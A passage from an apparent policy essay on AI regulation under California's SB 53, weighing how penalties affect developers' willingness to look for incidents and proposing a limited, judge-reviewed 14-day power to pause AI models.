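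But the figure of 80 incidents came from OpenAI, and Bonta then used it against the company. A competitor that had kept quiet about its own incidents, or never looked for them, would have given him less to quote. Heavier penalties would give developers more reason not to look for incidents, unless legislators punished concealment more severely than the incidents.

A power to halt models carries a more serious risk. Officials who misjudge a test result could take a model away from hospitals, or from engineers who use it to fix security flaws. A wrongful month-long halt would also cost the developer in the earlier example $50 million. A government could also use the power to punish a company for its politics. Every later attorney general would inherit the power, so people who trust the present one with it also have to consider the successors.

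A narrower power would reduce these risks. Officials could order a pause of up to 14 days if they had specific evidence of imminent danger, or if a developer had skipped a safeguard that its own framework required. To extend the pause, they would have to convince a judge advised by an independent technical expert. Fourteen days might be long enough to run a skipped test. In the earlier example, a pause of that length would also cost the developer about $23 million, many times the penalty for a single violation of SB 53.
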